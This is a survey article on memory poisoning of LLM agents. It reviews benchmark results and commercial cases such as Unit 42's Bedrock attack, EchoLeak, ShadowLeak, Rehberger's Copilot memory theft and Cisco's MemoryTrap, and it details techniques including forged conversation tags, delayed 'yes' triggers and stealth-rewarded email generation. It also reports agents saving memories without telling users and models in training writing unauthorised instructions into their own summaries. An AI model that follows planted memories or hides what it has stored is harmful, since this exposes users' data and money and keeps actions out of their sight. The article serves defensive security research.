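Researchers disagree about whether memory poisoning is a new kind of attack. Dash and colleagues argue that it is fundamentally different from prompt injection because a poisoned memory needs only one successful write, while an injected instruction must be in the context window each time it is to have an effect. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* makes the same distinction and says that ordinary prompt injection disappears when the conversation closes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also treats writable memory as a qualitatively different threat, because its contents persist, build on one another and spread.

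Xie and colleagues see memory poisoning as an older attack, prompt injection, that can now persist in storage. They call it cross-session stored prompt injection, after stored cross-site scripting, a well-known attack on websites. In that attack, somebody posts a comment containing program code, the site saves the comment, and the browsers of later visitors run the code. With an agent, the attacker's text enters in one session, is stored, returns to the context window in a later session and changes what the agent does there. *MemHarmBench* (2026) takes a similar view and separately measures whether an agent encounters an instruction, retains it and later adopts it.

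Xie and colleagues treat the existing terms "indirect prompt injection" and "memory poisoning" as compatible. The first describes how the text arrived, and the second describes which part of the system it corrupted. An email that gets an agent to save a false preference is an example of both.

Classifying memory poisoning as prompt injection works well for strong-signal attacks, such as a web page that tells an agent to remember something. These make up 1,800 of the 3,240 cases in MPBench. The classification works less well for the other 1,440, the weak-signal attacks. A delivery note that names the wrong carrier contains no instruction to obey, and the agent saves the claim because it looks useful. That is closer to a false passage in a document index than to prompt injection. Dash and colleagues therefore have a good case for a separate category, based on the weak-signal attacks rather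 than on how long the effect lasts. The distinction matters in practice because tools that look for injected instructions caught far fewer of the weak-signal texts in Dash and colleagues' tests.

A website can stop code stored in saved comments from running by marking the comments as plain text, but language models still have no equivalent way to separate data from instructions.

The two main public catalogues group these attacks differently. According to AlgeriaTech, entry ASI06 ("Memory and Context Poisoning") in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 covers an agent's stored context, embeddings and RAG stores, so it includes both memory poisoning and corpus poisoning. MITRE ATLAS lists RAG poisoning and the poisoning of an agent's context separately.

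Separate entries are probably more useful for a company working through such a list. Suppose an import job files the false email about Halden's bank account, and an agent that reads the email also saves the new account number as a note. Under ASI06 this is one problem, and an administrator might consider it solved after deleting the email from the index, even though the agent would still have its note.

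## What a false memory does in later sessions

Stored text can influence a later session only when the system puts it into that session's context, as Xie and colleagues point out. Suppose an agent has saved a note with a false bank account for Halden, the pump supplier. The note has no effect until somebody asks about paying Halden, the memory system fetches the note, and the agent relies on it instead of the genuine record.

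### The chance that all three steps succeed

An attack on memory therefore needs a write, a retrieval and a use. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the two later steps as well as the write. The chance that the whole attack works is

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{write})\times P(\text{retrieve}\mid\text{write})\times P(\text{use}\mid\text{write and retrieve})$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". Take GPT-5.5, a false memory meant to change how the assistant responds, and a later question on a related subject. The model saved 99.8% of such memories, the memory system retrieved 92% of them, and 54% of those in context affected the answer:

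$$0.998\times 0.92\times 0.54\approx 0.50$$

This is an estimate, because the three rates come from different sets of cases. The write rate covers 500 pairs of documents and goals. For the later steps, the researchers put false memories into the store themselves, so that they would have enough cases to study even for a model with a low write rate. To measure use, they always placed the memory in the context, even if the memory system would not have found it.

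The researchers also followed one set of 100 related cases through all three steps. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in all 100, the memory system retrieved it in 95, and it affected the conversation in 58. When they loaded every stored memory into the context instead of selecting some, the false memory affected 54 conversations. With only 100 cases, the margin of error is about ten points, so the results of 50%, 54% and 58% are roughly consistent. About half of the attacks on GPT-5.5 worked from start to finish.

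The table gives the results for the five models that the researchers followed through the whole chain.

| Model | Behaviour goals, related question | Agent actions, related task | Behaviour goals, unrelated question | Agent actions, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 63% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 65% | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 60% | 0% | 5% |
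| Kimi K2.6 | 69% | 66% | 1% | 3% |

Claude's rate for agent actions was only 3% almost entirely because it refused to save the false memories. It saved three out of 100 and acted on all three. When the researchers put the memories directly into the store, Claude carried out the attacker's action in 60% of related tasks, which was the lowest rate of the six models but still unsafe.

### Why plausible, relevant memories do most harm

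The subject of the later question matters more than the choice of model. The ranges below cover the five models above and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Measure | Related question or task | Unrelated question or task |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour goals: retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Behaviour goals: used once in context | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Agent actions: retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent actions: used once in context | 60–89% | 6–17% |

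The paper's introduction gives 60–89% as a retrieval rate, but its results table shows that this is the rate of use.

A false memory that is relevant to the user's request is easier to retrieve, and the model has more reason to apply it. Pulipaka and colleagues call the second effect contextual assimilation. For example, a false note that the user prefers a certain hotel chain looks like an ordinary preference that the assistant should remember. If the user asks for a hotel in Hamburg, recommending that chain both answers the question and serves the attacker, so there is no conflict that might alert the assistant. The note is irrelevant to a conversation about spreadsheets, so the model leaves it out.

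This explanation fits the kinds of false memory that worked best. False preferences for a product affected 41.5% of conversations, invented personal attributes 40%, and smears against a competitor 34%, averaged over six models and over both related and unrelated questions. The models often treated an invented health condition or money problem as a firm requirement and rebuilt the answer around it.

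Among notes meant to influence an agent's actions, those designed to leak data were one of the two hardest kinds to get into memory for every model. Once stored, however, they were the kind every model acted on most, in 44% to 67% of tasks. A request to save such a note may look suspicious, but a stored note about where to upload exported files resembles a note about any other working habit.

The retrieval rates in the table come from a design in which a small language model reads all the stored memories and picks the useful ones. Many products use embedding search instead, which returns the best *k* memories even if none of them is relevant. Pulipaka and colleagues tested embedding search on a store of 40 to 60 memories. For unrelated questions, it returned false behaviour memories 34–44% of the time with *k* = 15 and 3–6% with *k* = 5. It returned false agent-action memories 98–99% of the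 time even with *k* = 5, because requests to an agent and memories about how to do things use similar language.

Most of those unwanted retrievals would probably have no effect. When the researchers loaded all memories into the context, between 0% and 11% of the attacks on agent actions succeeded in unrelated tasks. But the models' responses usually neither used nor mentioned the irrelevant note, so the user would not learn that it was there. The note would stay in the store and could still affect the answer to a later question that it fits.

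### Memory loaded at the start or searched on demand

How an agent reads its memory can matter as much as what the memory contains. Dash and colleagues compared memory writes on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. After each successful write, they started a new session and asked a question on a related subject. The false memory influenced the agent's answer or actions in an average of 64.70% of these sessions on Hermes (across six attacks) and 17.40% on OpenClaw (across five).

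Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two systems load memory. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false note is in context before the user types anything. OpenClaw retrieves notes only when the agent calls its memory search tool, so a false note stays out of any session in which the agent doesn't search.

Multiplying each attack's write rate by its later influence gives the share of all attempts that affected a later session.

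| Attack | OpenClaw: influence once written | OpenClaw: whole chain | Hermes: influence once written | Hermes: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 44.23% | 8.1% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | 13.79% | 9.4% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim before compaction | 11.31% | 5.1% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 5.93% | 0.5% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past task | 11.72% | 3.7% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
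| Step planted in a new skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 61.67% | 36.0% |

Across the five attacks that apply to both agents, Hermes saved the false content about twice as often as OpenClaw, but the whole attack succeeded about eight times as often on Hermes (44.0% against 5.3%). The experiment can't show how much of this gap comes from how the agents load memory, because they also differ in other ways and nobody has tested Hermes with on-demand search.

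Stored commands influenced Hermes more than stored facts did. A command such as "always skip this check" applies whenever the subject comes up, while a false fact matters only if the answer depends on it. This result is consistent with the finding that plausible memories do the most harm, since every follow-up question in this test was related to the false memory.

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, studied two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which keep standing instructions in ordinary files in the user's workspace. Here too, the agent loads one kind of file at the start of every session and opens others, such as notes on a project's preferred software, only if it follows an instruction to do so.

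Outside content rarely got these agents to overwrite their own instruction files, in contrast to the high write rates found elsewhere. The agents may treat such files as more privileged than ordinary notes. But when the researchers planted hostile text directly in the files, it could affect both the current session and later ones, at rates that varied a lot with the model and the attacker's goal. An attacker may not need the agent to get text into such a file, because developers often share their configurations publicly and others paste them into their own.

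### One poisoned tool result in 155 sequences of tasks

*MemoryDojo*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Microsoft and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, tracks one planted text through up to 60 ordinary tasks, such as creating a calendar event from emails, updating a standing order, comparing rental cars or posting to Slack. Testing over many tasks can show how long a false memory lasts and whether it multiplies, which a single follow-up question cannot.

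Each task is a new session with an empty context window. The memory system first supplies whatever it retrieves as relevant. The agent then does the task, and the memory system saves what it selects from the session. The attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool result, usually in the first task, and the attacker does nothing after that.

The benchmark has 155 sequences. In 93 of them, all tasks come from one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack). Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences with a memory that already holds about 50 harmless conversations. The team ran the sequences with five open-source memory systems:

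- **A-MEM** saves a note on each session and links related notes.
- **Graphiti** turns sessions into a network of facts about people and things.
- **Letta** keeps a small core memory that is always in context, plus archives that it searches.
- **Mem0** extracts individual facts from a session.
- **Memora** also extracts facts, but links them to records of the sessions they came from.

The attacker's goals were simple enough for a program or a language model to check, such as transferring $10 to a given account, sending a fixed email or recommending a certain hotel. Task-level reach measures the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and sequence-level reach measures the share of sequences in which it did so at least once. Both measures exclude the session in which the planted text arrived, so any effect must have come through memory.

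#### Before and after tuning the text

The team first tried fixed texts, then had a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, improve them. The model received a description of the memory system and tested its drafts on made-up tasks outside the benchmark. After each round, it got feedback on whether the text had failed to enter memory, had entered memory but not been retrieved, or had been retrieved without affecting the agent. The table shows the results for sequences in one domain, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent.

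| Memory system | Later tasks affected, before → after tuning | Sequences affected at least once, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.02% → 44.01% | 45.70% → 70.97% |
| Graphiti | 7.76% → 9.31% | 24.73% → 30.11% |
| Letta | 15.30% → 46.26% | 16.67% → 50.54% |
| Mem0 | 7.90% → 21.02% | 14.52% → 39.78% |
| Memora | 20.38% → 29.76% | 38.71% → 66.67% |

Before tuning, four of the five systems stored at least part of the planted text in nearly every sequence, so their results differ because of later steps. Graphiti stored it in 98% of sequences but retrieved it for only 33% of later tasks. In one banking run, it kept the text word for word in its record of the session, but its search returned only short facts extracted from that record, and the attacker's instruction wasn't among them. In Memora, by contrast, a harmless fact that matches the new task can bring back the whole session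 it came from, including the planted text.

Tuning helped with a different step of the attack in each system. With Mem0, the text got into memory more often (77% of sequences, up from 61%). With Letta, retrieval rose only from 65% to 72% of later tasks, but the share of those retrievals that led the agent to act rose from 24% to 64%. Letta's two reach figures are also unusually close together, which suggests that the attack either failed completely or, once the text was in core memory, affected almost every later task.

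With the tuned text and A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 19% of the sessions in which the text arrived and in 44% of later tasks, so its behaviour in the first session gave little warning. With Letta, however, a user might well notice a problem, because the agent completed 54% of its legitimate tasks with the tuned text, down from 69% with the untuned text.

The tuned texts also worked, to varying degrees, on three models that the optimiser had not targeted. With Letta and GLM-5.3-Flash, the memory system gave the agent the text in every later task, and the agent acted on it in 15% of them. With Memora and GPT-5.4-mini, the agent acted on it in 49% of tasks, and 85% of sequences were affected at least once.

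#### Persistence and spread

A false memory can last through persistence, where the original entry stays in the store and keeps being retrieved, or through spread, where its content also gets into new entries or existing entries that were harmless. *MemoryDojo* calls this spread propagation.

Suppose the original note tells the agent to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address. The agent retrieves the note in March and sends the copy. The memory system then saves a record of the March invoice, including the extra recipient. In April, the agent retrieves both the note and the record of having followed it. *MemoryDojo* suggests that several entries may make an instruction look like an established requirement.

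The team measured spread by checking every later task that received planted content from the memory system to see whether that content included a copy outside the original entries.

| Memory system | Retrievals that included a spread copy, before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 40% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 18% | 37% |
| Letta | 23% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 22% | 46% |
| Memora | 38% | 52% |

The systems mostly retrieved the spread copies together with the original. Every system retrieved a copy alone in less than 18% of these retrievals, and Letta did so in about 1%. Still, an administrator who deleted only the original note could leave working copies behind. The benchmark makes spread somewhat harder than it might be in practice, because it leaves retrieved memories out of the session record it passes to the memory system. A copy can therefore arise only from what the agent said or did,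 or from the memory system rewriting its own entries.

#### Other subjects, a fuller memory and distance in time

Mixing the four domains lowered the rates, mainly because many of the later tasks were unrelated to the attacker's goal. With A-MEM, the agent acted on the planted text in 22% of tasks from the targeted domain and 4% of tasks from the others. Retrieval fell much less, from 82% to 66%, so the agent still usually received the text but had less reason to use it, as in Pulipaka and colleagues' unrelated tasks.

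The attack weakened further when the memory already held a history of harmless conversations, which averaged 48 sessions. The fair baseline for this result is the same mixed tasks with no history.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, no history → with history | Sequences affected at least once, no history → with history |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.24% → 4.66% | 46.77% → 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 2.73% → 1.54% | 25.00% → 12.90% |
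| Letta | 14.29% → 0% | 37.90% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.43% → 2.58% | 32.26% → 21.77% |
| Memora | 8.44% → 5.32% | 60.48% → 45.16% |

The planted text entered memory about as often as before but competed with more notes when the system searched for relevant ones. Letta went from the most affected system to the only one with no successful attacks. *MemoryDojo* suggests that existing notes may have influenced what Letta promoted to its core memory, so the planted text rarely got in. An attacker might do better by tuning the text against memories that already held notes, since the optimiser tested its drafts only on agents that started with empty memories.

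In the mixed sequences without a history, task-level reach was also lower for four systems more than 30 tasks after the poisoning than in the first ten. With Letta, it stayed at about 15% because the core memory remains in context however old its contents are. The same design that keeps a new text out of an established memory can preserve one that arrives early, so a new employee's agent may be a better target than one that has worked with somebody for a year.

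#### Why a low rate per task can still be dangerous

With Memora and a full memory, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of sequences contained at least one such task because the risk adds up over many tasks. At 5.32% per task, the chance of at least one harmful act in 20 independent tasks is $1-(1-0.0532)^{20}$, or 66%. The benchmark's sequences had between 4 and 59 tasks after the poisoned one, and the same formula predicts that 59% of them would contain a harmful act. The observed share was lower because harmful acts clustered, averaging about two and a half per affected sequence.

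Whether the rate per task or per sequence matters more depends on the harm. A false preference for a hotel chain does a little harm each time it affects a booking, so the share of tasks affected is a fair measure of the damage. One payment to a false bank account may cost the company the whole sum even if the other 19 tasks go well, so the rate per sequence matters more.

### A text tuned for writing, retrieval and use

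Attackers can't simply improve a text for one step, because saving and retrieval interfere with each other. Zang, Wang and colleagues measured this in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (September 2026), using four earlier attacks and four memory systems. Adding words to make a text easier to retrieve lowered its average write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems then reworded what they saved, which lowered retrieval from 93.1% to 77.9%.

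Their own attack, PipePoison, works on whichever step is holding the text back. The attacker builds a local copy of an agent with memory, runs a draft through it, and scores writing, retrieval and use from 0 to 1 as *w*, *r* and *u*. The method then compares three losses:

$$\ell_w=1-w,\qquad \ell_r=w(1-r),\qquad \ell_u=w\,r\,(1-u)$$

A later step can have a large loss only if the steps before it are working, so the method doesn't revise a text for retrieval while the memory system is still discarding it. With *w* = 0.9, *r* = 1 and *u* = 0.4, the losses for storage, retrieval and influence are 0.1, 0 and 0.54. Influence has the largest loss, so a language model revises the part of the draft meant to influence the agent. When the attacker doesn't know which memory system the victim uses, the method tests each draft on several different local systems.

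Zang and colleagues tested PipePoison on 300 tasks with 12 combinations of agent software and memory system. Each victim's memory held 1,000 harmless entries, including the correct answers. On average, 76.1% of the planted texts entered memory with their meaning intact, and 73.4% went on to achieve the attacker's aim in a later session. The best earlier attack reached 54.3%, and Pulipaka and colleagues' attack reached 35.7%. Without planted text, the agents did what the attacker wanted 0.35% of the time.

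The success rate was 58–74% on systems that the attacker had not copied, and 59–69% with 3,000 harmless memories. Zang and colleagues always asked a later question on the attacker's chosen subject, whereas *MemoryDojo*, which found much lower rates for a full memory, averages over all later tasks. A company can expect roughly the higher rates when a question concerns the attacker's subject, and roughly the lower ones over a week of mixed work.

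PipePoison succeeded less often under two ordinary settings. Its success rate fell from 67–73% to 34–39% when the memory system returned only its best match instead of five matches. It fell from 71–76% to 47–52% when the planted text arrived among ten tool results instead of alone, because the agent saved less of the planted text.

### What the simulations leave out

*MemHarmBench* comes closest to office work. In one of its 288 cases, an agent writing an expense summary names the wrong company as the recipient of a reimbursement because its memory still holds a rule from a note that has since been removed. Across four combinations of agent and model, rules that came from outside content and stayed in memory changed 59% to 76% of the later decisions they targeted. In 56% of cases on average, the agent adopted the attacker's value, finished the rest of the task and showed no odd behaviour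 such as getting stuck in a loop, so an employee would receive a complete expense summary with one wrong name.

The agents in this benchmark had more reason than usual to trust the rule, because the user had explicitly asked them in the first session to adopt a working convention. The other experiments favor the attacker in different ways. In all of them, the agent is certain to read the planted text or find it already in memory, and in most it then gets a question that suits the text. An outsider who emails a company can't count on the agent seeing the text or getting such a question.

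The simulated users are also unusually passive. None opens the list of saved memories, corrects a wrong preference or asks why the agent suggested a hotel they dislike. In *MemoryDojo*, the agent can transfer the $10 without anyone's approval, but many companies require a second person to approve a payment to a new account. That person could catch the false Halden account, or approve the payment because the request looks normal and the agent appears to have always used that account number.

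The experiments also leave out some conditions that help an attacker. *MemoryDojo* plants one text per sequence, but a real attacker can send an email every week. Its longest sequence has 60 tasks, which a busy employee's agent might finish in a few days. Every agent in these experiments serves a single user, not a team.

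## Cases found in commercial products

Since 2024, researchers and security companies have reported both kinds of poisoning in commercial AI products. The reports differ in how much they prove. Some researchers attacked an agent they built themselves, while others attacked a service that customers were already using. Two reports show that outsiders tried to attack real users, but not that they succeeded. The strongest evidence would be a loss traced to a planted text.

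### Agents that researchers set up themselves

Some published examples are hypothetical. In a threat model from August 2026, the security company Forcepoint imagines an agent that reads about a fake travel-support firm and saves it as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the agent recommends the firm. This is plausible because relevant false memories were effective in the benchmarks, but nobody reported it happening.

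*When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes a working attack by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, and switched on its memory. The attacker in this test has no access to the assistant and has to persuade a user to give the assistant a link.

The link leads to a guide to national parks with hidden text below the visible part. The hidden text targets the summary that a language model writes when the session ends, so the assistant still answers the user's question about the parks normally. The page contains forged copies of the tags that mark where a conversation starts and stops, so the summarising model treats part of the page as its own instructions. The model then adds the attacker's instructions to the summary under an invented heading.

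Bedrock loads that summary into the agent's system instructions in every later session, and developers can keep it for up to 365 days. When the user came back several days later to book a flight, the assistant booked it and also sent the booking details to the attacker's server in an ordinary web request, but the user saw only a confirmation.

Unit 42 showed one successful run and gave no success rate. It used Amazon's default prompts but left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter, switched off. Amazon said the filter's prompt-attack policy provides effective protection. Unit 42 agreed that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this attack, and it did not call the problem a flaw in Bedrock. It published no test with the filter on, so it is unclear whether the filter would stop a reworded version of the page.

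Unauthorised instructions can also enter a summary without an attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in training had written such instructions into their own compaction summaries.

Unit 42 also examined Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, another Amazon service for running agents, and found a weakness in its permissions. The starter toolkit can automatically create the role under which an agent runs, and Unit 42 considers that role a significant risk because it gives an agent access to other agents' data. An attacker who controls one agent might reach another's memory without having to get any text past a model.

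### One email to a personal agent

The Bedrock attacker needed the victim to submit a link. An attacker needs less help if the agent checks the victim's email by itself. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) studies this case with an attack called MemGhost, in which a stranger sends a single email and never sees how the agent reacts.

Since the attacker gets only one try, the practice happens beforehand on a local imitation of a personal agent. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to write the emails. For each draft, the training program calculated a reward

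$$R=R_{\text{inj}}\,(R_{\text{stl}}+\lambda)$$

where $R_{\text{inj}}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the false memory got into the agent's stored files. The program cut this score to a fifth if the memory landed in a file that the agent has to search for, instead of one that it always loads. $R_{\text{stl}}$ measures how little the agent's visible reply gave away. The small constant $\lambda$ leaves some reward for a draft that gets the memory saved but reveals it to the user, which gives the model something to learn from early in training.

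The researchers then tested the trained model on 56 new cases, delivering its emails among harmless ones through a real mail server. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, its reply didn't reveal this, and the memory changed its answer to a question in a later session. Except in the last column, the table shows the share of cases that met all three conditions.

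| Agent and model | Agent checks email on a timer | User asks it to check email | User also asks what it did | Memory saved even when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% | 67.9% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% | 87.5% |
| Agent built with the Claude Code SDK, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% | 33.9% |

The best-known figures, 87.5% (49 of 56 cases) and 71.4% (40 of 56), come from runs on a timer, when the user is away and the agent often sends no message. Their margins of error are about nine and twelve points. The 71.4% figure is for a personal agent the team built from Anthropic's development kit, not for Claude Code as customers receive it.

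MemGhost's success depended on training. When five kinds of handwritten email asked the agent to save the memory quietly, neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 ever saved it. DataSentinel, a filter that inspects emails for injected instructions, missed about 92% of MemGhost's emails.

The simplest countermeasure was for the user to add a sentence asking the agent to list what it had checked and done. This reduced the attack's end-to-end success rate on OpenClaw from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the memory in about two thirds of cases, but it nearly always disclosed this in its answer. The countermeasure helps only if the user asks for the list, reads it and then removes the memory.

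Several design choices favoured the attacker. The test had no spam filter, and each agent began with a clean workspace, although a memory full of ordinary notes had weakened attacks in *MemoryDojo*. The researchers also kept only the 108 of 200 possible false memories that changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when planted directly, which probably raises the success rate for this combination.

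Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated containers with invented users. They promised to inform the affected developers before publication but reported no response.

According to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), timed runs are risky partly because OpenClaw processed them in the same session as the user's conversation, so text it read in the background could later end up in long-term memory. The researchers tested a version from January 2026 on a replica of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A fix proposed in February would remove uneventful background runs from the session record, but the researchers argue that the shared session remains a risk.

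### False reports and stolen data in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers from a company's emails, chats and documents, which makes it the most prominent commercial target for attacks on retrieval. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates attacks by a dishonest employee who can share a file with colleagues. In the paper's example, a saleswoman who wants the sales director to close a profitable region writes a sales report with false figures.

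The false report did not work by itself, because Copilot presented both it and the genuine report, with links to each, and a director who saw them would know that something was wrong. The saleswoman then added a sentence to the false report stating that it overruled all other reports, and Copilot used only the false one. Another instruction made Copilot leave out the citation, and a sentence marking the content as confidential made it refuse to answer any questions about the region.

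The attack needed both corpus poisoning (the false figures) and prompt injection (the added sentences), whereas CorruptRAG works without giving the model instructions.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured timing but not success rates. With between 100 and 500 genuine documents on the subject, the false report took between one and seven minutes to change Copilot's answers. After the attacker deleted the report, its contents kept appearing in answers for 42 seconds on average, with a broken citation. That is little time to mislead anyone, but if a colleague copies an answer into a new document, the false information can remain there after the report is gone.

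The paper's sample answers combine the genuine report's revenue figures with the false report's percentage falls, so they may be illustrations instead of exact records. The team's *ConfusedPilot* website extends the warning to other RAG systems, but the team tested only Copilot. The paper describes no specific fix by Microsoft. It mentions Prompt Shield, Microsoft's tool for detecting injected instructions in retrieved documents, and notes that even an accurate detector will miss some attacks.

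In 2025, the company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot that could be exploited without an insider. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot retrieved the email, it followed the instructions, collected other company data it could access, and put the data into a web request that the attacker could read.

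Only the first step, in which the attacker placed a text where the retriever would find it, resembles corpus poisoning. The rest is prompt injection used to steal data. The attacker wasn't trying to make Copilot give a false answer, and the employee might have received an accurate one.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both classified it as exploitable without a click from the victim. Microsoft repaired the service and reported no known use against customers. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, describes it in the subtitle as the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that the product was real, not that there were known victims.

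A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network might not have seen it. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no evidence of real victims here either.

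### False memories in chat assistants

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has demonstrated memory poisoning on several widely used assistants. In 2024, he used untrusted content to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it send the user's later messages to his server. OpenAI closed the route used to send the messages. In early 2025, he used a document to plant false facts about the user in Gemini's memory. Google rated the risk as low.

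*Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a write-up on Rehberger's site Embrace The Red, describes a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A user uploads what looks like a biography of Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. Copilot summarises it, then asks whether the information was helpful. A reply of either "yes" or "no" triggers an instruction hidden in the document, and Copilot saves a false memory. Dash and colleagues' benchmark includes the same kind of delayed command.

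According to the false memory, the user wants Copilot to display any password or code in a preview page. When the user mentions one in a later conversation, Copilot opens the preview. The page loads a file from Rehberger's server, and the browser sends the password or code to the server as part of the file's web address. The theft continues until somebody deletes the memory.

The only sign of the memory write is the line "Memory updated" in small type. Copilot's memory was on by default for companies, and according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to it left no entry in the audit log. An administrator investigating a leak would therefore have had no record of when the false memory was saved.

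Microsoft reported the memory attack as fixed in December 2025 and the preview route as fixed in March 2026, and it gave the flaws a public identifier, CVE-2026-24299. Rehberger suspects that the memory fix consists of extra model training and content filters. If so, the fix makes the attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out. Blocking the preview route stops theft through it even if an attacker plants a false memory.

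### A software package that rewrites Claude Code's notes

In 2026, Cisco researchers reported that they had poisoned Claude Code's memory without getting the model to save anything. The memory is stored in text files on the user's computer, and any program running under the user's account can edit them.

The attack starts when a developer asks Claude Code to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The project depends on a package, and Claude offers to install it. If the developer approves, an installation script overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changes a settings file so that text chosen by the attacker enters the context before each prompt. Turning off automatic memory doesn't help, because the script adds a command that turns it back on whenever Claude Code starts.

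The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, where the model treats text as highly authoritative. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep an API key, a password that lets one program use another, it recommended putting the key directly in the shared source code. It also advised against safer alternatives and gave no warning.

Anthropic stopped adding memories to the system prompt in version 2.1.50. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher names the finding MemoryTrap and describes the change as the right fix. The change makes the memories less authoritative, but it doesn't stop a script from rewriting them. Anthropic holds that programs running as the user may edit the user's settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking what they install.

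Anthropic has a point, because an attacker who can run a script on a developer's computer can already steal files or install spyware. Still, poisoned notes may remain after the package is removed, and few people would look for malicious advice in a notes file. Gadgil and colleagues found that coding agents tend not to rewrite instruction files, but that doesn't stop this attack, because an ordinary program does the writing instead of the agent.

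### "Summarize with AI" links

All of these cases come from researchers. The best evidence that anyone else has tried to poison assistants' memories is a February 2026 report by Microsoft. The people behind those attempts were mostly trying to promote their businesses. Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts designed to put a promotional message into an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and food. Every company was a real business, and one sold security products.

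#### How a link becomes a memory

Many websites now have a button for summarising the page with AI. The button links to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity or Grok, and the link's address can contain a prompt. When a visitor clicks, the assistant opens with that prompt already in its input field. Microsoft says the prompts run automatically, though on some assistants the visitor may still have to press a key.

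The buttons that Microsoft collected asked the assistant for a summary, but also told it to remember the company behind the button as a trusted source, or as the first place to look for information on some subject. Visitors could see the full prompt by hovering over the link and reading a long web address, which few people do.

Suppose a pump manufacturer publishes a buying guide with such a button, and a purchasing clerk clicks it. The assistant summarises the guide and saves a note that the manufacturer is an authority on industrial pumps. Three months later, the clerk asks the assistant to compare pump suppliers. If the assistant retrieves the note, it may favour the manufacturer, and the clerk has no reason to connect the recommendation with the button.

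The text of the link arrives as the user's own message, unlike an instruction hidden in a document or email. An assistant that carefully separates the user's words from outside content would therefore still attribute the request to the user. The request also looks like something a user might want, since people do tell assistants which sources they trust. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved most such requests when they came directly from the user.

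#### What the companies wanted remembered

Most of the prompts that Microsoft quotes are short. An education service asked to be treated as a trusted source for citations, a planning service as the general platform for organising events, and a financial blog as the main source on cryptocurrency in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts inserted passages of marketing copy, including a list of product features. One promoted a website whose name was easy to confuse with that of a well-known site.

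Microsoft traced the technique to free tools, including a software package called CiteMET and plugins for websites, so the companies probably didn't have to invent it. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI memory. A marketing department can add one without knowing much about language models, and might see it as the next form of search engine optimisation.

Microsoft compares the practice to search engine manipulation and adware. It also warns that the harm could go beyond the claims of the company using it. An assistant that treats a website as a reliable source might also rely on the comments on its pages, which anyone can write.

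#### Whether the attempts worked

Microsoft demonstrated the mechanism on one assistant. It made a link for a fictional website, clicked it, and found the site listed as a trusted source in the assistant's saved memories. Microsoft didn't show how often the links in circulation succeeded, or whether any of the 50 prompts changed what a real user's assistant later recommended.

Microsoft says only that the effectiveness of the real links varied between assistants and over time, and gives no figures for clicks, saved memories or altered recommendations. The report opens with a hypothetical story in which a finance chief commits millions to a fictional cloud provider on a poisoned assistant's advice. Its examples about investments, children's games and news are also hypothetical.

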